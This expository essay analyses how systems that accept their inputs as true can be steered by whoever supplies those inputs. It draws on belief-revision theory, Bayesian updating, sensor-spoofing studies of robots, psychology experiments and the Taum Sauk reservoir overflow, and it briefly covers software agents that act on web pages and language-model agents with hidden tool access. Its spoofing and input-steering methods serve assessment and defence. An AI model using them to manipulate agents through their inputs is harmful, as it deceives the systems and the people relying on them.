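# How a system with one trusted source of evidence can be steered through its inputs

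## Closed systems, trusted inputs and what steering means

Steering a system through its inputs means choosing the reports it receives about the world so that it believes, and therefore does, what the chooser wants. Anything that acts on reports can be steered this way, whether it is a thermostat with one thermometer, a ship whose autopilot takes its position from satellites, or a software agent that reads web pages before it sends a payment. Roboticists study this as sensor spoofing. Philosophers study an older, related question, which is how far people may rely on what others tell them.

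The extreme case is a system that accepts every input as true and has no other way to learn about the world. Few real systems fit that description exactly, but some come closer than their designers intended. To find out how close a system comes, we need a model of its parts.

### The parts of the model

A controller keeps the water in a tank 2.00 metres deep. The tank has an area of 10 square metres and a rim at 3.00 metres, and a single gauge measures the depth. The controller opens an inlet when the reading drops below 2.00 metres and a drain when it rises above that.

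The true depth of the water is the world state. The gauge and its wire form the input channel, the route by which reports about the world reach the system. The controller stores a belief state, which is its current account of the world. An update rule combines this belief state with a new input to produce the next belief state. A policy assigns an action to each belief state. The action changes the depth, the gauge measures the new depth, and the cycle repeats.

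The supplier is whoever or whatever determines what arrives on an input channel, honest or not. While the gauge works, the water is the supplier. A supplier can send fabricated evidence, meaning inputs that do not come from the state of the world they are supposed to reflect. It can also send filtered evidence, meaning true inputs with others left out. If the surface of the tank ripples, someone who passes on only the readings from the troughs, unaltered, will make the water seem shallower than it is.

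"Belief" is a technical word here and implies nothing about a mind. The tank controller's belief state is one number, the latest reading. More elaborate systems store a probability for every state the world might be in, which is the usual meaning of the term in research on planning under uncertainty. There, as Zhang (2013), in *Planning with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, sets out, a system that takes action a and then observes o₊ revises its beliefs by the rule

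b₊(s₊) = c Σₛ P(s₊, o₊ | s, a) b(s)

To get the new probability of a state s₊, the formula takes each state s the world might have been in before, multiplies the old probability of s by the chance that the action would lead from s to s₊ and produce that observation, and adds up the results. The constant c scales the new probabilities so that they sum to one. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) restates the standard result that such a belief state is a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions, so a system that has it gains nothing by going back over the full history. The result assumes that the system has the right model of how observations arise. A supplier who sets the observations makes that model wrong, and the formula then accurately summarizes observations that misrepresent the world.

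The whole cycle fits in four lines, which follow the formulation of LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*:

- input = h(world state)
- new belief state = φ(old belief state, input)
- action = π(new belief state)
- next world state = f(world state, action)

The world state appears in the first and last lines but not in the update rule φ or the policy π, so the world can affect the system's decisions only through the input. LaValle and colleagues also distinguish the h in the system's model from the actual h. The tank controller's model treats the reading as equal to the depth, but the actual reading is the depth minus the gauge's error. Where the two versions of h differ, the system can end up in what they define as an illusion, a belief state that is plausible under its own model but does not match the facts.

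### What makes a system closed

A closed system is one whose beliefs and actions depend on the world only through what its input channels have delivered. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely as "evidence closure". A system is closed if, whenever two worlds have given it the same evidence history up to some moment, each of its decisions at that moment has the same probability distribution in both. This is different from what philosophers call epistemic closure, a principle about knowing what follows from the things one knows. Because the definition compares distributions, a closed system may act at random, but a fact for which it has no evidence cannot change the probabilities of its decisions.

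Yi and colleagues want their agents to have this property. They study language models that play Minecraft, where valuable ores are buried out of sight. The usual software tools for such agents look up the nearest ore in the game's loaded data, including ore behind solid rock, so a high score does not show that the agent searched for anything. When the system could use only what it had seen or touched, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32 to 40 per cent of runs, compared with 76 to 94 per cent with the usual access to hidden data.

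In a further test, they restricted what two models saw and what they could ask, but let the tools keep reading hidden data while carrying out commands. That access alone recovered 70 per cent of the score gap for one model and 98 per cent for the other. An assessor who had inspected only the text going into the model would have wrongly called the system closed, because a system's inputs include everything its tools read.

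Yi and colleagues built test cases that show a drawback of closure. In one, the agent sees an animal, which then moves while out of view. A closed agent has to head for the place where it last saw the animal, so it fails. They count this failure as a pass because it proves that nothing leaked. For a designer worried about false inputs, the same behaviour means that the agent will act on its record whether or not that record matches the world.

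Closure is always relative to a list of channels, so an agent with access to the game's hidden data is still closed with respect to that larger body of data. The proof that closure carries over from the tools to the whole agent also requires the agent's starting state and random seeds to be independent of the world it enters. Real systems seldom start with no information, so the list should also include facts built in by designers or training, though these cannot reflect later changes. Closure limits the agent's decisions, not the physical world, so water will run over the rim at 3.00 metres whatever the controller has stored.

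### Believing every input and having no other source

A system is credulous if its update rule always accepts new input as true. Finding out whether a particular system can refuse an input takes some investigation. Credulity is separate from whether one party determines everything the system receives. A closed system can have fifty channels with fifty different suppliers, and a system with one channel can still be hard to fool.

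| | Other suppliers provide some of the inputs | One supplier determines every input |
|---|---|---|
| **The update rule can refuse an input** | The system can compare sources and discard one that disagrees. | The supplier must stay within what the update rule accepts. A refusal blocks a false belief but provides no true one. |
| **The update rule accepts every input** | False inputs shift the beliefs, and true inputs pull them part of the way back. | The supplier chooses the beliefs, and through them the actions. |

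In the bottom left cell, a second source reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose the tank has a second, accurate gauge, and the controller averages the two readings without ever rejecting either. If the first gauge reads low by some amount, the average reads low by half that amount, and the water settles too high by the same half. In the top right cell, a controller that rejects an absurd reading from its only gauge has no better figure to use instead, so at best it can shut the valves and call for help. The bottom right cell is the only one where nothing counteracts the supplier.

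Human communities show the same two defects. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members never hear certain voices, often by accident, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust all outsiders. A community can be both to some degree. The two need different remedies because exposure to the missing evidence can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members may have heard in advance that outsiders would contradict them.

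The echo chamber complicates the table because its members reject many sources, but the wrong ones, so a group with plenty of sources available ends up depending on a few. A machine can also end up relying on too few of its sources. LaValle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved a piece of cardboard around a robot vacuum cleaner so that it kept triggering the robot's contact sensor. The robot mapped a smaller room than the real one and reported that it had finished cleaning, although its depth sensor had measured some walls further away. A second source protects a system only if the update rule gives that source enough weight to change the outcome.

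### How control of inputs becomes control of actions

In a closed system, the update rule determines each new belief state from the previous one and the latest input, so the belief state after any number of inputs depends only on the starting state and the sequence received. The policy then determines the action, or the probability of each action if it involves chance. A supplier who sets every input and knows the starting state, the update rule and the policy can therefore work out which actions each sequence would produce and send the sequence that produces the actions the supplier wants.

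If a system is closed and has a single supplier of inputs, its actions are a function of the supplier's choices, however credulous it is. Credulity affects how much the supplier can choose from. When the update rule accepts everything, the supplier can produce any belief that an input can express with just one input. If the rule rejects some inputs, the supplier can produce fewer beliefs or has to produce them in smaller steps.

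*Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) simulates a robot being steered through its sensor inputs. The robot estimates its position from the strength of signals from three towers, and at each step it moves three tenths of the way from its estimated position towards its goal. A second party controls the strength of the signals. The robot started at (20, 30) with its goal at (40, 40). After 31 steps its position estimate matched the goal, but the robot was at (0, 0), where the second party wanted it. When the robot's update rule also required each new estimate to lie within a plausible distance of the last, the second party still achieved the same result, but in 64 steps.

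Those conditions favour the supplier, who in this model sees the full state of the world and faces a robot with no dedicated defence against spoofing. Mathematically, steering requires the robot's movements to depend on its position estimate. Otherwise, the supplier could change the estimate to anything without affecting how the robot moves.

More generally, steering can only select among actions that the policy already contains. No gauge reading will make the tank controller sound an alarm if it has no alarm. Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025) give a numerical example in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*. Their simulated robot crosses a five-by-five grid with a hazardous cell in the middle, locating itself with seven sensors, and an attacker may relabel the sensors' signals before the run begins. Without interference, the robot enters the hazard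 with probability 0.085. Relabelling one signal raises the probability to 0.720, and relabelling two raises it to 0.861. It levels off at 0.864, however much relabelling the attacker is allowed.

The robot's policy contains only the commands "north" and "east", so no set of false signals can make it turn back for a cell it has already passed. This probably explains only part of the ceiling, because the robot also slips sideways in a fifth of its moves, and an attacker who had to fix the relabelling in advance cannot respond to the slips. An attacker able to choose each signal during the run might do better. But the robot would still slip, so controlling a system's actions does not give an attacker full control over their results.

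Steering as defined here also excludes direct changes to the system's internal state. LaValle and colleagues make the same exclusion for the receiver, which for a living creature would rule out drugs and brain implants. Someone who can rewrite the controller's memory or policy has a different and greater power, which an assessment of the input channels will not measure.

### The tank that overflows at a reading of 2.00 metres

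Now suppose the tank's gauge develops a fault and reads low by a further 0.05 metres each hour. As the reading falls, the controller lets in water until the reading is back at 2.00 metres. After one hour the true depth is 2.05 metres, and the controller has added half a cubic metre of extra water (0.05 metres times 10 square metres). After t hours the true depth is 2.00 + 0.05t metres. The water reaches the rim at 20 hours, when the tank holds 10 cubic metres more than it should. If the controller corrects promptly, every reading up to that moment is 2.00 metres.

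The controller works perfectly throughout. Better control would not help, because the more exactly it holds the reading at 2.00 metres, the more exactly the error in the reading determines the water level. The effect is the same whether the error comes from corrosion or from a person who wants a flood. Steering strictly requires choice, so a fault does not steer the system, but it takes the system along a path that someone steering it could have chosen.

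Something very similar happened at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri on 14 December 2005, when pumps overfilled a mountaintop reservoir and the embankment gave way. According to *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by investigators at FERC, the US federal energy regulator, the pipes that held the level gauges had come loose and bowed, which lifted the gauges and made them read low. They showed 1,593.72 feet, about 1.2 metres too low, when the water was at about 1,597.7 feet and the lowest part of the wall was at 1,596.99 feet. David A. Lieb of the Associated Press reported that the dispatcher later told state regulators his computer readings had shown nothing unusual while water was running over the top.

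Taum Sauk also had two backup probes that were supposed to stop the pumps when they got wet. But both sat higher than the lowest part of the wall, and after a software change, the pumps would stop only if both stayed wet for a full minute. The operator, AmerenUE, had discovered the loose pipes in October and set the pumps to shut off two feet early. That would have been enough if the gauges' error had not grown to four feet. In the reservoir's last minutes, the decision to keep pumping depended on the bad gauges alone.

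An assessor who wants to find such a weakness beforehand has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. Which input channels does the system have, counting what its tools read, who or what supplies each one, and is the system closed with respect to that list?
2. Can the update rule refuse an input, and on what grounds?
3. Which situations are indistinguishable to the system, in that they would deliver exactly the same inputs, or inputs with the same probabilities?
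4. How far, and how fast, can a supplier move the system's beliefs and actions?
5. Would a consistency check, which tests whether inputs agree with one another and with a model of how the world behaves, catch the false data?
6. How many independent sources does the system need, where a source counts as independent only if corrupting it takes a separate act or fault?
7. Can the system carry out an active test, an action that lets it see whether its inputs respond as the real world would, without the supplier predicting it?

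## Checking whether the system can refuse an input

The tank controller's whole update rule is "new belief = latest reading", so a reader can see that it never refuses an input. Most update rules are longer, and an assessor needs a test that works on all of them. A credulous rule accepts every possible input in every possible belief state, so finding one input that a rule refuses in one state is enough to show that the rule isn't credulous.

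An assessor who can read the rule should look for anything that could make it refuse an input, such as a range limit, a comparison with the previous value or a line that discards a message. An assessor who can't read it has to send trial inputs to a test copy, starting with absurd ones. A single refusal shows that the system can refuse an input. If the system accepts every trial input, it may still refuse one that nobody tried.

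Some rules accept an input gradually. Suppose the controller moves its stored depth one fifth of the way towards each new reading. If the stored depth is 2.00 metres and a broken gauge keeps reporting 3.00, it rises to 2.20 metres after one reading and 2.89 after ten. An assessor should treat this rule as credulous, because it delays the full effect of a false reading but does not refuse it.

### The success postulate

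The standard theory of how to take in information that may contradict existing beliefs is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set K of sentences, together with everything that follows logically from them. Revising K by a new sentence p produces a new set, written K * p. The theory doesn't prescribe one way of doing this. It lays down postulates that any rational rule should satisfy, and two of them matter here:

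- **Success:** K * p contains p.
- **Consistency:** K * p contains no contradiction, unless p contradicts itself.

The success postulate is a formal definition of credulity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls it the most controversial of the six basic postulates, since an agent may reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. A defender can reply that the agent has already chosen to accept the input before the theory applies, which leaves only the problem of fitting it in with the agent's other beliefs. Delgrande points out in *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* that one can make this assumption. But a system that implements only the AGM theory has no earlier stage at which to make that choice.

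Suppose the tank controller also receives messages about its drain. The first reports that the drain was shut at noon, and the second reports that it was open at noon. Success requires the controller to believe the second message, and consistency then requires it to drop the first. If the same two messages arrive in the opposite order, the controller ends up believing that the drain was shut, so the order of delivery alone decides what it believes.

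The controller also keeps no record of the conflict, because its beliefs are about the drain, not the messages. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's widely used addition to the theory makes this explicit with the postulate that if q contradicts p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. A controller that has received two incompatible reports therefore believes exactly what it would have believed after the second one alone, and it has no grounds for suspecting the channel. Booth (2005) notes in *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision* that some theorists find this postulate problematic.

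Trusting the later report is sensible if the world has changed between the two reports. If the second message had reported that the drain was open at one o'clock, it would not have contradicted the first. Attaching a time to each sentence distinguishes a change from a contradiction. To test for credulity, an assessor should send two contradictory reports about the same moment, in both orders, and check whether the system detects the contradiction.

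Success also lets a supplier implant any consistent claim with a single input, including a claim that joins several beliefs with "and". In the extreme case, the supplier sends a description of a world that settles every question the system's language can express. The system's new beliefs must include this description, and every other sentence either follows from it or contradicts it, so this one input replaces the system's entire set of beliefs.

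Real channels are narrower than this, and a gauge can transmit only a depth. But a false message can also damage beliefs about other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that keeps only the input and its consequences whenever the input contradicts the old beliefs, yet still satisfies the AGM postulates. Under that rule, one false report about the drain would erase what the controller knew about the inlet and the rim. Theorists have proposed extra postulates to protect unrelated beliefs, but an assessor can't assume that a given system follows them.

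### Certainty and zero priors in Bayesian updating

Systems that store probabilities can be just as credulous. The usual way to take in an input s is conditioning, which gives every proposition x the new probability

P′(x) = P(x and s) / P(s)

If x is s itself, the result is 1, so the system becomes certain of whatever it has just received and gives "not s" a probability of zero. If a second report contradicts the first, the formula divides by zero and has no answer. In the drain example, an AGM controller believes the last report, while a controller that conditions on the content of each message can never give up the first.

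A related problem arises when the system gives tampering a prior probability of zero. Let T be the hypothesis that someone is tampering with the channel. After any evidence e to which the system gave nonzero probability, Bayes' rule sets the probability of T to P(e | T) P(T) / P(e). If P(T) starts at zero, it stays at zero, however strange the evidence. Designers seldom set this zero explicitly. More often they leave tampering out of the list of possible states of the world, which has the same effect. An assessor should therefore check whether that list contains any state in which the channel is wrong.

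Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed, allows uncertain inputs. The input is no longer "s is true" but "the probability of s is now q", and the other probabilities follow:

P′(x) = P(x | s) q + P(x | not s) (1 − q)

Suppose the tank will overflow with probability 0.9 if the inlet has jammed open and 0.1 if it hasn't. An input that sets the probability of a jam to 0.8 then sets the probability of an overflow to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This leaves the system uncertain about both, and later inputs can change either probability. But Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine q, which is 0.8 in this example. If the supplier of the input chooses q, the supplier still dictates how strongly the system believes the inlet has jammed.

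A better repair is to change what the system treats as evidence. When it receives a message that p, it can be sure only that the channel delivered that message. It should condition on that fact, using a model of how the channel might deliver the message when p is false.

Suppose the controller assigns equal probabilities to the drain being open and shut. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the channel reporting the truth and 0.1 to the channel being stuck on "shut". The channel then reports "shut". This report is certain if the drain is shut and has a probability of 0.1 if the drain is open, so the probability that the drain is shut rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. The probability that the channel is stuck rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. If an inspector the controller trusts then finds the drain open, the controller can conclude that the channel is stuck. It reaches the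 same conclusion if the inspector's report comes first.

Repeating the message changes nothing in this model, because a stuck channel would repeat it anyway. Repetition matters a great deal in Delgrande's model, where a sensor is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of one another. One report raises the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.8, a second raises it to 0.94, and five raise it above 0.999. Delgrande proves that an agent using this kind of sensor may not believe a claim after one report but will come to believe it after enough of them, provided it gave the claim some chance to begin with. That is reasonable for random noise. But if someone controls the sensor, the errors aren't independent, and that person can get the claim believed just by repeating it.

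Conditioning on the report thus lets the system refuse an input, but how well this works depends on the model of the channel. This method also can't expose a supplier who sends exactly what an honest channel would send, because the inputs are then equally likely under both explanations.

### Rules that can refuse

Belief revision theorists have also designed rules that give up the success postulate. Each rule needs some knowledge in advance and fails when that knowledge is wrong or when a false input agrees with it.

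Makinson's screened revision (1997) protects a set of core beliefs. The system accepts an input if it is consistent with the core and otherwise ignores it. For the tank, the core might include "the depth is between 0 and 3.00 metres". This would block a reading of 40 metres. It wouldn't have helped with the drifting gauge, whose readings stayed at 2.00 metres while the water rose to the rim. It could even do harm, because the controller would ignore a correct reading of 3.02 metres during an overflow.

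Booth observes that when the core never changes, the system will reject a contrary input whether it arrives once or a billion times, so repetition can't correct an error in the core. He finds this reasonable when the repeated inputs all come from a single source, but less so otherwise. He therefore adds a second type of input that can revise the core. This lets errors in the core be corrected, but it also gives an assessor another channel to examine, because a supplier who can send these inputs can remove the protection.

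Booth also asks what should happen to a rejected report. In his example, a six-year-old boy says he had lunch at school with King Gustav, and his parent doesn't believe him. Then the television news reports that the king made a surprise visit to a local school. The boy's story now looks much more credible, but a parent who had forgotten it couldn't reconsider it. A system should therefore keep a log of the inputs it refuses.

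Credibility-limited revision is more general. The designer specifies a set C of credible sentences. If an input belongs to C, the system revises its beliefs by it in the ordinary AGM way, and if not, the beliefs stay as they were. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) defines this rule and proves that, under certain conditions on C, it behaves exactly like one with a set of core beliefs.

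A weakness of the definition is that two sentences can each be credible even though they can't both be true. Hansson and colleagues give a claim and its negation as the obvious example. "The drain was open at noon" and "the drain was shut at noon" would both belong in C. Inside C the rule satisfies the success postulate, so the system still ends up believing whichever report comes later. Limits on credibility narrow the range of claims a supplier can implant, but they don't make the system any more careful about claims within that range.

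After refusing an input, a system that uses screened or credibility-limited revision keeps its earlier beliefs, which may soon be false in a changing world. *Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) adds a middle verdict for inputs that aren't credible enough to believe but are credible enough to cast doubt. The system responds to such an input by giving up the belief that contradicts it and adopting nothing in its place. A controller would then treat the depth as unknown, which helps only if its policy contains a safe action for that belief state.

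Unlike these rules, trust-sensitive revision takes account of who sent the input. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that he has a viral infection and that the jewel in his necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel.

Hunter does this by listing, for each source, which situations the source can tell apart. The example has four situations, since the patient is either sick or well and the jewel is either real or fake. The patient trusts the doctor to distinguish sick from well but not real from fake. So the patient treats the report "sick, and the jewel is fake" as evidence for both situations in which the patient is sick, and picks the more plausible of the two. A patient who already believed the jewel was real will keep believing it.

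The method requires the system to have information about each source's expertise beforehand and to identify which source really sent each report. Hunter makes clear that it deals with mistakes rather than lies. A source can implant any belief within the area where the system trusts it, and if the system trusts it on everything, the method reduces to ordinary AGM revision. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) shows that sources can sometimes gain by passing on misleading information. This kind of filter offers no protection to a system with one trusted gauge.

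Ideally, a system would learn from conflicts which sources to trust. *Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) illustrates why the original AGM theory can't do this. Sophia believes that weather forecasts are always reliable, and on Monday she hears one that predicts rain on Tuesday. Tuesday turns out sunny, so either she misheard the forecast or she trusted forecasts too much. To decide between these, she needs to know whether she believes more firmly that she heard correctly or that forecasts are reliable. But the theory specifies only what she believes after Monday's revision, not how firmly she holds each belief.

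*Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) describes a system that revises beliefs and trust together. In the main example, a blood test that everyone accepts as reliable shows that patient 1 has condition X. Dr A says that patient 2 has it too, and Dr B disagrees. So far the system can conclude only that the doctors aren't both experts on X. It then receives an earlier report in which Dr A said that patient 1 did not have X. The test contradicts this report, so Dr A is not an expert on X, and the system can accept Dr B's report on patient 2. The order in which the reports arrive makes no difference. Unlike the AGM controller with its two messages about the drain, this system uses the conflict as evidence about its sources.

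The example depends on the blood test, which is the one completely reliable source that the framework assumes. The framework also assumes that expertise is fixed and that sources are honest, making false reports only when they stray outside their expertise. Reports from the reliable source satisfy the success postulate, so the system is still credulous toward that source. A supplier who controlled the blood test could implant a false diagnosis and, by deliberately contradicting Dr A, make the system distrust an honest expert. One of the rules Singleton and Booth propose adds up a penalty for each report that a possible world fits badly. A repeated report therefore counts again, which a supplier might also exploit.

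In a system with a single channel, sources can't conflict. Adding more sources helps only if they meet certain conditions of independence, and following the majority doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Whether people believe first and doubt later

Psychologists have asked whether people can refuse a claim as they take it in, or only afterwards. On a view associated with Descartes, people first understand a claim and then accept or reject it, whereas on a view associated with Spinoza, understanding a claim already involves believing it, and rejecting it takes a further step. If Spinoza was right, the human update rule satisfies the success postulate at first, and people make corrections later if they have time.

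Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone tested this in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993). In their first experiment, participants read reports of two robberies as the text crawled across a screen. The experimenters told them that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. For some participants the false statements made the crimes seem worse, and for others they made them seem milder. Half of the participants also had to watch for a particular digit and press a button when it appeared. Afterwards, everyone recommended prison sentences. The averages, in years, were:

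| | False statements made the crimes seem milder | False statements made the crimes seem worse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not distracted** | 6.03 | 7.03 | 1.00 |
| **Distracted** | 5.83 | 11.15 | 5.32 |

Distracted participants gave much longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crimes seem worse, even though red text marked them as false. Gilbert and his colleagues concluded that people believe what they read and need spare attention to stop believing it.

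Later experiments cast doubt on how general this is. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov, in *Believe It or Not* (2005), pointed out that learning a statement is false often tells a reader almost nothing. Hearing that someone doesn't own a television says something about the person, but hearing that they don't walk barefoot to work does not. When a statement was informative even if false, distraction did not make participants more likely to remember it as true. Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann, in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009), found that people with strong background knowledge against a claim could reject it even when distracted.

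Marion Vorms and colleagues, in *Plausibility Matters* (2022), repeated an earlier experiment from Gilbert's group and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which participants tended to remember as false. Chris Street and Alan Kingstone (2017) offered a different explanation for the bias. Distracted people may be undecided and guess when forced to choose between true and false. When participants could say they were unsure, the bias disappeared.

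Some evidence points the other way. In *The Power of the Truth Bias* (2018), Myrto Pantazi, Mikhail Kissine and Olivier Klein also used crime reports containing statements marked as false, and found that these statements influenced judgements even without distraction.

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argued more broadly against the view that people are credulous. They reasoned that people depend so heavily on communication that they must have ways of guarding against misinformation, some directed at the source and some at the content. They compared this vigilance to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but keep a low level of watch and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. They also objected that the statements in Gilbert's experiments had little relevance to the participants, so the participants had no reason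 to be vigilant about them.

These results don't support the claim that people automatically believe everything they understand. People quickly reject a claim when they know something that counts against it. They do worse when they have no background knowledge about a claim, and a system with one source is in that position for nearly every claim. Gilbert's experiment also suggests a test for machines that check an input only after it has entered the belief state. An assessor should put such a system under heavy load and find out whether it can act before the check finishes.

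### A system that refuses everything

John Carpenter's film *Dark Star* (1974) shows the opposite failure. The crew of a spaceship destroys unstable planets with talking bombs. One bomb has been ordered to detonate, but a fault keeps it attached to the ship, and it refuses to disarm. An officer, Doolittle, goes outside to reason with it. He persuades it that it can't be certain the order was real, because it knows the outside world only through its sensors. The bomb returns to its bay to think this over. When another crew member, Pinback, tells it to disarm, it replies, "You are false data," and ignores him. It concludes that nothing exists except itself, and explodes.

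Doolittle's premise is correct, since any closed system depends on its inputs in this way. But the doubt he raises applies equally to every input, including the instruction that would have saved the ship. Even if the bomb refuses inputs, it still has beliefs and a policy, and it acts on them.

The same failure can occur in the formal models. Hunter proves that if a system doesn't trust a source to distinguish any state from any other, no report from that source will ever change its beliefs. A Bayesian controller that starts out certain that its channel is stuck on "shut" will learn nothing about the drain from a report of "shut", and no later evidence can reduce that certainty. A tank controller that rejects every reading while its inlet is open can't be steered through its gauge, but it also rejects accurate readings and will keep filling the tank until it overflows.

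An assessor needs to test the system with false inputs that it ought to refuse and with true inputs that contradict its current conclusions. Stricter limits on what the system accepts improve the results on false inputs but tend to worsen them on true ones. A designer who lets the system refuse inputs also has to decide what it will do after refusing, and who can overrule it through a route that the supplier doesn't control.

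## Finding the situations the system cannot tell apart

Even if an update rule can refuse inputs, some false inputs give it no grounds for doing so. The tank's drifting gauge gave the same readings as an accurate one would have, so no update rule could have used them to work out which gauge the controller had. An assessor needs to find pairs of situations like this before they arise.

### Looking for pairs that matter

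Adding the same amount to the true depth and to the gauge's error leaves the reading unchanged, so a reading of 2.00 metres fits any number of situations:

| Gauge | True depth | Reading | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | Leave the valves shut |
| Reads 0.50 m low | 2.50 m | 2.00 m | Drain |
| Reads 1.00 m low | 3.00 m | 2.00 m | Drain at once |
| Reads 0.50 m high | 1.50 m | 2.00 m | Fill |

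Confusing two situations is dangerous only when they call for different actions. To find such pairs, an assessor can take each action that could do serious damage, describe one situation where it would be right and another where it would be disastrous, and ask what would make both produce the same inputs. For the tank, a gauge that reads a metre low would do this. The controller's safety therefore depends on the assumption that the gauge never fails this way, and the assessor can ask what supports that assumption.

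The gauge itself can't support it. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) point out in *The View from Within* that, for physical observers in general, a record doesn't determine what the observer knows. The observer also needs background knowledge of the interaction that produced it.

Statisticians call this problem a failure of identification. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that if two sets of goals would produce behavioural data with the same distribution, no method that uses only those data can infer which goals an agent has. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Control engineers have a similar concept, the undetectable attack, which produces measurements that normal operation could also have produced.

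A designer can sometimes find a safe action without knowing which of the possible situations is the real one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider all the goals that fit the data equally well and choose the option with the best worst-case result across them. If the tank's gauge never reads more than 0.60 metres low, a reading of 2.00 metres means the depth is at most 2.60 metres, which is below the rim. The early shut-off at Taum Sauk worked on the same principle, but it failed because the gauges' error grew larger than the safety margin.

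### Why equal likelihoods leave the odds unchanged

Let F be the hypothesis that the inputs are fabricated, H the hypothesis that they are honest, and e everything received so far. Writing Bayes' rule for each hypothesis and dividing one by the other gives

P(F | e) / P(H | e) = [P(e | F) / P(e | H)] × [P(F) / P(H)]

The left side is the odds of fabrication after the evidence, the middle term is the likelihood ratio, and the last term is the odds before the evidence. If honest and fabricated inputs are equally likely to look like this, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

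For a series of readings, the overall ratio is the product of the ratios for the individual readings, each calculated given the readings before it. If all of these ratios are 1, their product is also 1, so a system that initially assigns fabrication a probability of 1 per cent will still assign it 1 per cent after ten million readings.

A small imperfection in the fabrication can let the system detect it after enough readings. Suppose each reading is 1.01 times as likely under fabrication as under honesty. The odds of fabrication start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.01 with each reading, so they are even when 1.01ⁿ = 99. That gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 462 readings. After another 462, the probability of fabrication is 99 per cent.

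A small mistake is enough to produce a factor of 1.01. Ripples make honest readings of the tank's depth vary. Suppose these readings are independent and follow a bell curve. If a fabricator gets the average right but makes the spread 10 per cent too small, evidence of the fabrication builds up at about this rate. Some individual readings will look more honest than fabricated, but the combined evidence of fabrication grows as readings accumulate. Detection depends on small errors like this, so it would fail against a fabricator who reproduced the ripples perfectly.

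To use the error, the system also needs a model that represents the honest spread accurately and allows for a smaller one. If its model gives both kinds of input the same probability, a better model would solve the problem if their real probabilities differ, but not if they are equal. An assessor should find out whether they differ before recommending more analysis of the same data. A poor model can also make the system treat an honest supplier as dishonest. If calm weather made the real ripples 10 per cent smaller, a controller that didn't allow for weather would come to treat accurate gauge readings as false.

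Odds that never change can still affect decisions. If an undetected fabrication would cost 1,000 times as much as sending someone to look at the tank, a 1 per cent chance of fabrication justifies the visit. But the system will estimate the same chance whether or not anything is wrong.

### Descartes' deceiver and epistemic closure

René Descartes described the extreme case in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He imagined a powerful deceiver who causes all his experiences, so that the sky, the earth and his own body might be illusions. In the modern version, a computer feeds a brain in a vat the same signals it would receive from a body in the ordinary world. By stipulation, the experiences in both stories are the same as they would be in the ordinary world, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

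Descartes found one belief that the deceiver couldn't make false, which was that he existed while he was thinking. To recover his trust in the senses, he argued that God exists and would not deceive him. He wanted a guarantee about the supplier, and he looked for it in pure reasoning because his senses couldn't provide it.

Sceptics turn such stories into an argument with the help of the principle of epistemic closure: if you know p, and know that p implies q, you can come to know q. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

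1. You don't know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat.
2. If you know that you have hands, you can come to know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat.
3. So you don't know that you have hands.

The same argument applies to the tank controller. If it knew that the depth was 2.00 metres, it could work out that a gauge showing 2.00 wasn't reading a metre too low. But it doesn't know that the gauge isn't reading a metre too low, so it doesn't know the depth.

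Robert Nozick rejected the second premise by denying closure. On his account, you know something only if your belief tracks the truth, which requires that you wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. You can know that you have hands, because if you had lost them in an accident, you would have noticed. But you can't know that you aren't a brain in a vat, because if you were one, you would still believe that you weren't. So you can know the first fact without knowing the second, even though the first implies the second.

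Other philosophers keep closure and reject the first premise. G. E. Moore took it as certain that he had hands and concluded that he could know the sceptic's story was false. Reliabilists can offer an explanation of how, since they hold that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't prove the process is reliable. On this view, a controller with a sound gauge knows the depth, and may also know that it isn't being deceived.

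These replies concern whether the system has knowledge, and none of them gives it a way to detect deception. Two controllers could receive identical readings, one from an accurate gauge and the other from a gauge that reads a metre low. A reliabilist will say that only the first controller knows the depth. But both controllers have the same beliefs and will take the same actions, and neither can find out which gauge it has.

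Nozick's condition is useful to an assessor, who can ask whether the system would stop holding a belief if that belief were false. The controller would give up a false belief about the depth if a leak had made it false, but not if the gauge had drifted. The assessor can locate the blind spot this way but can't remove it.

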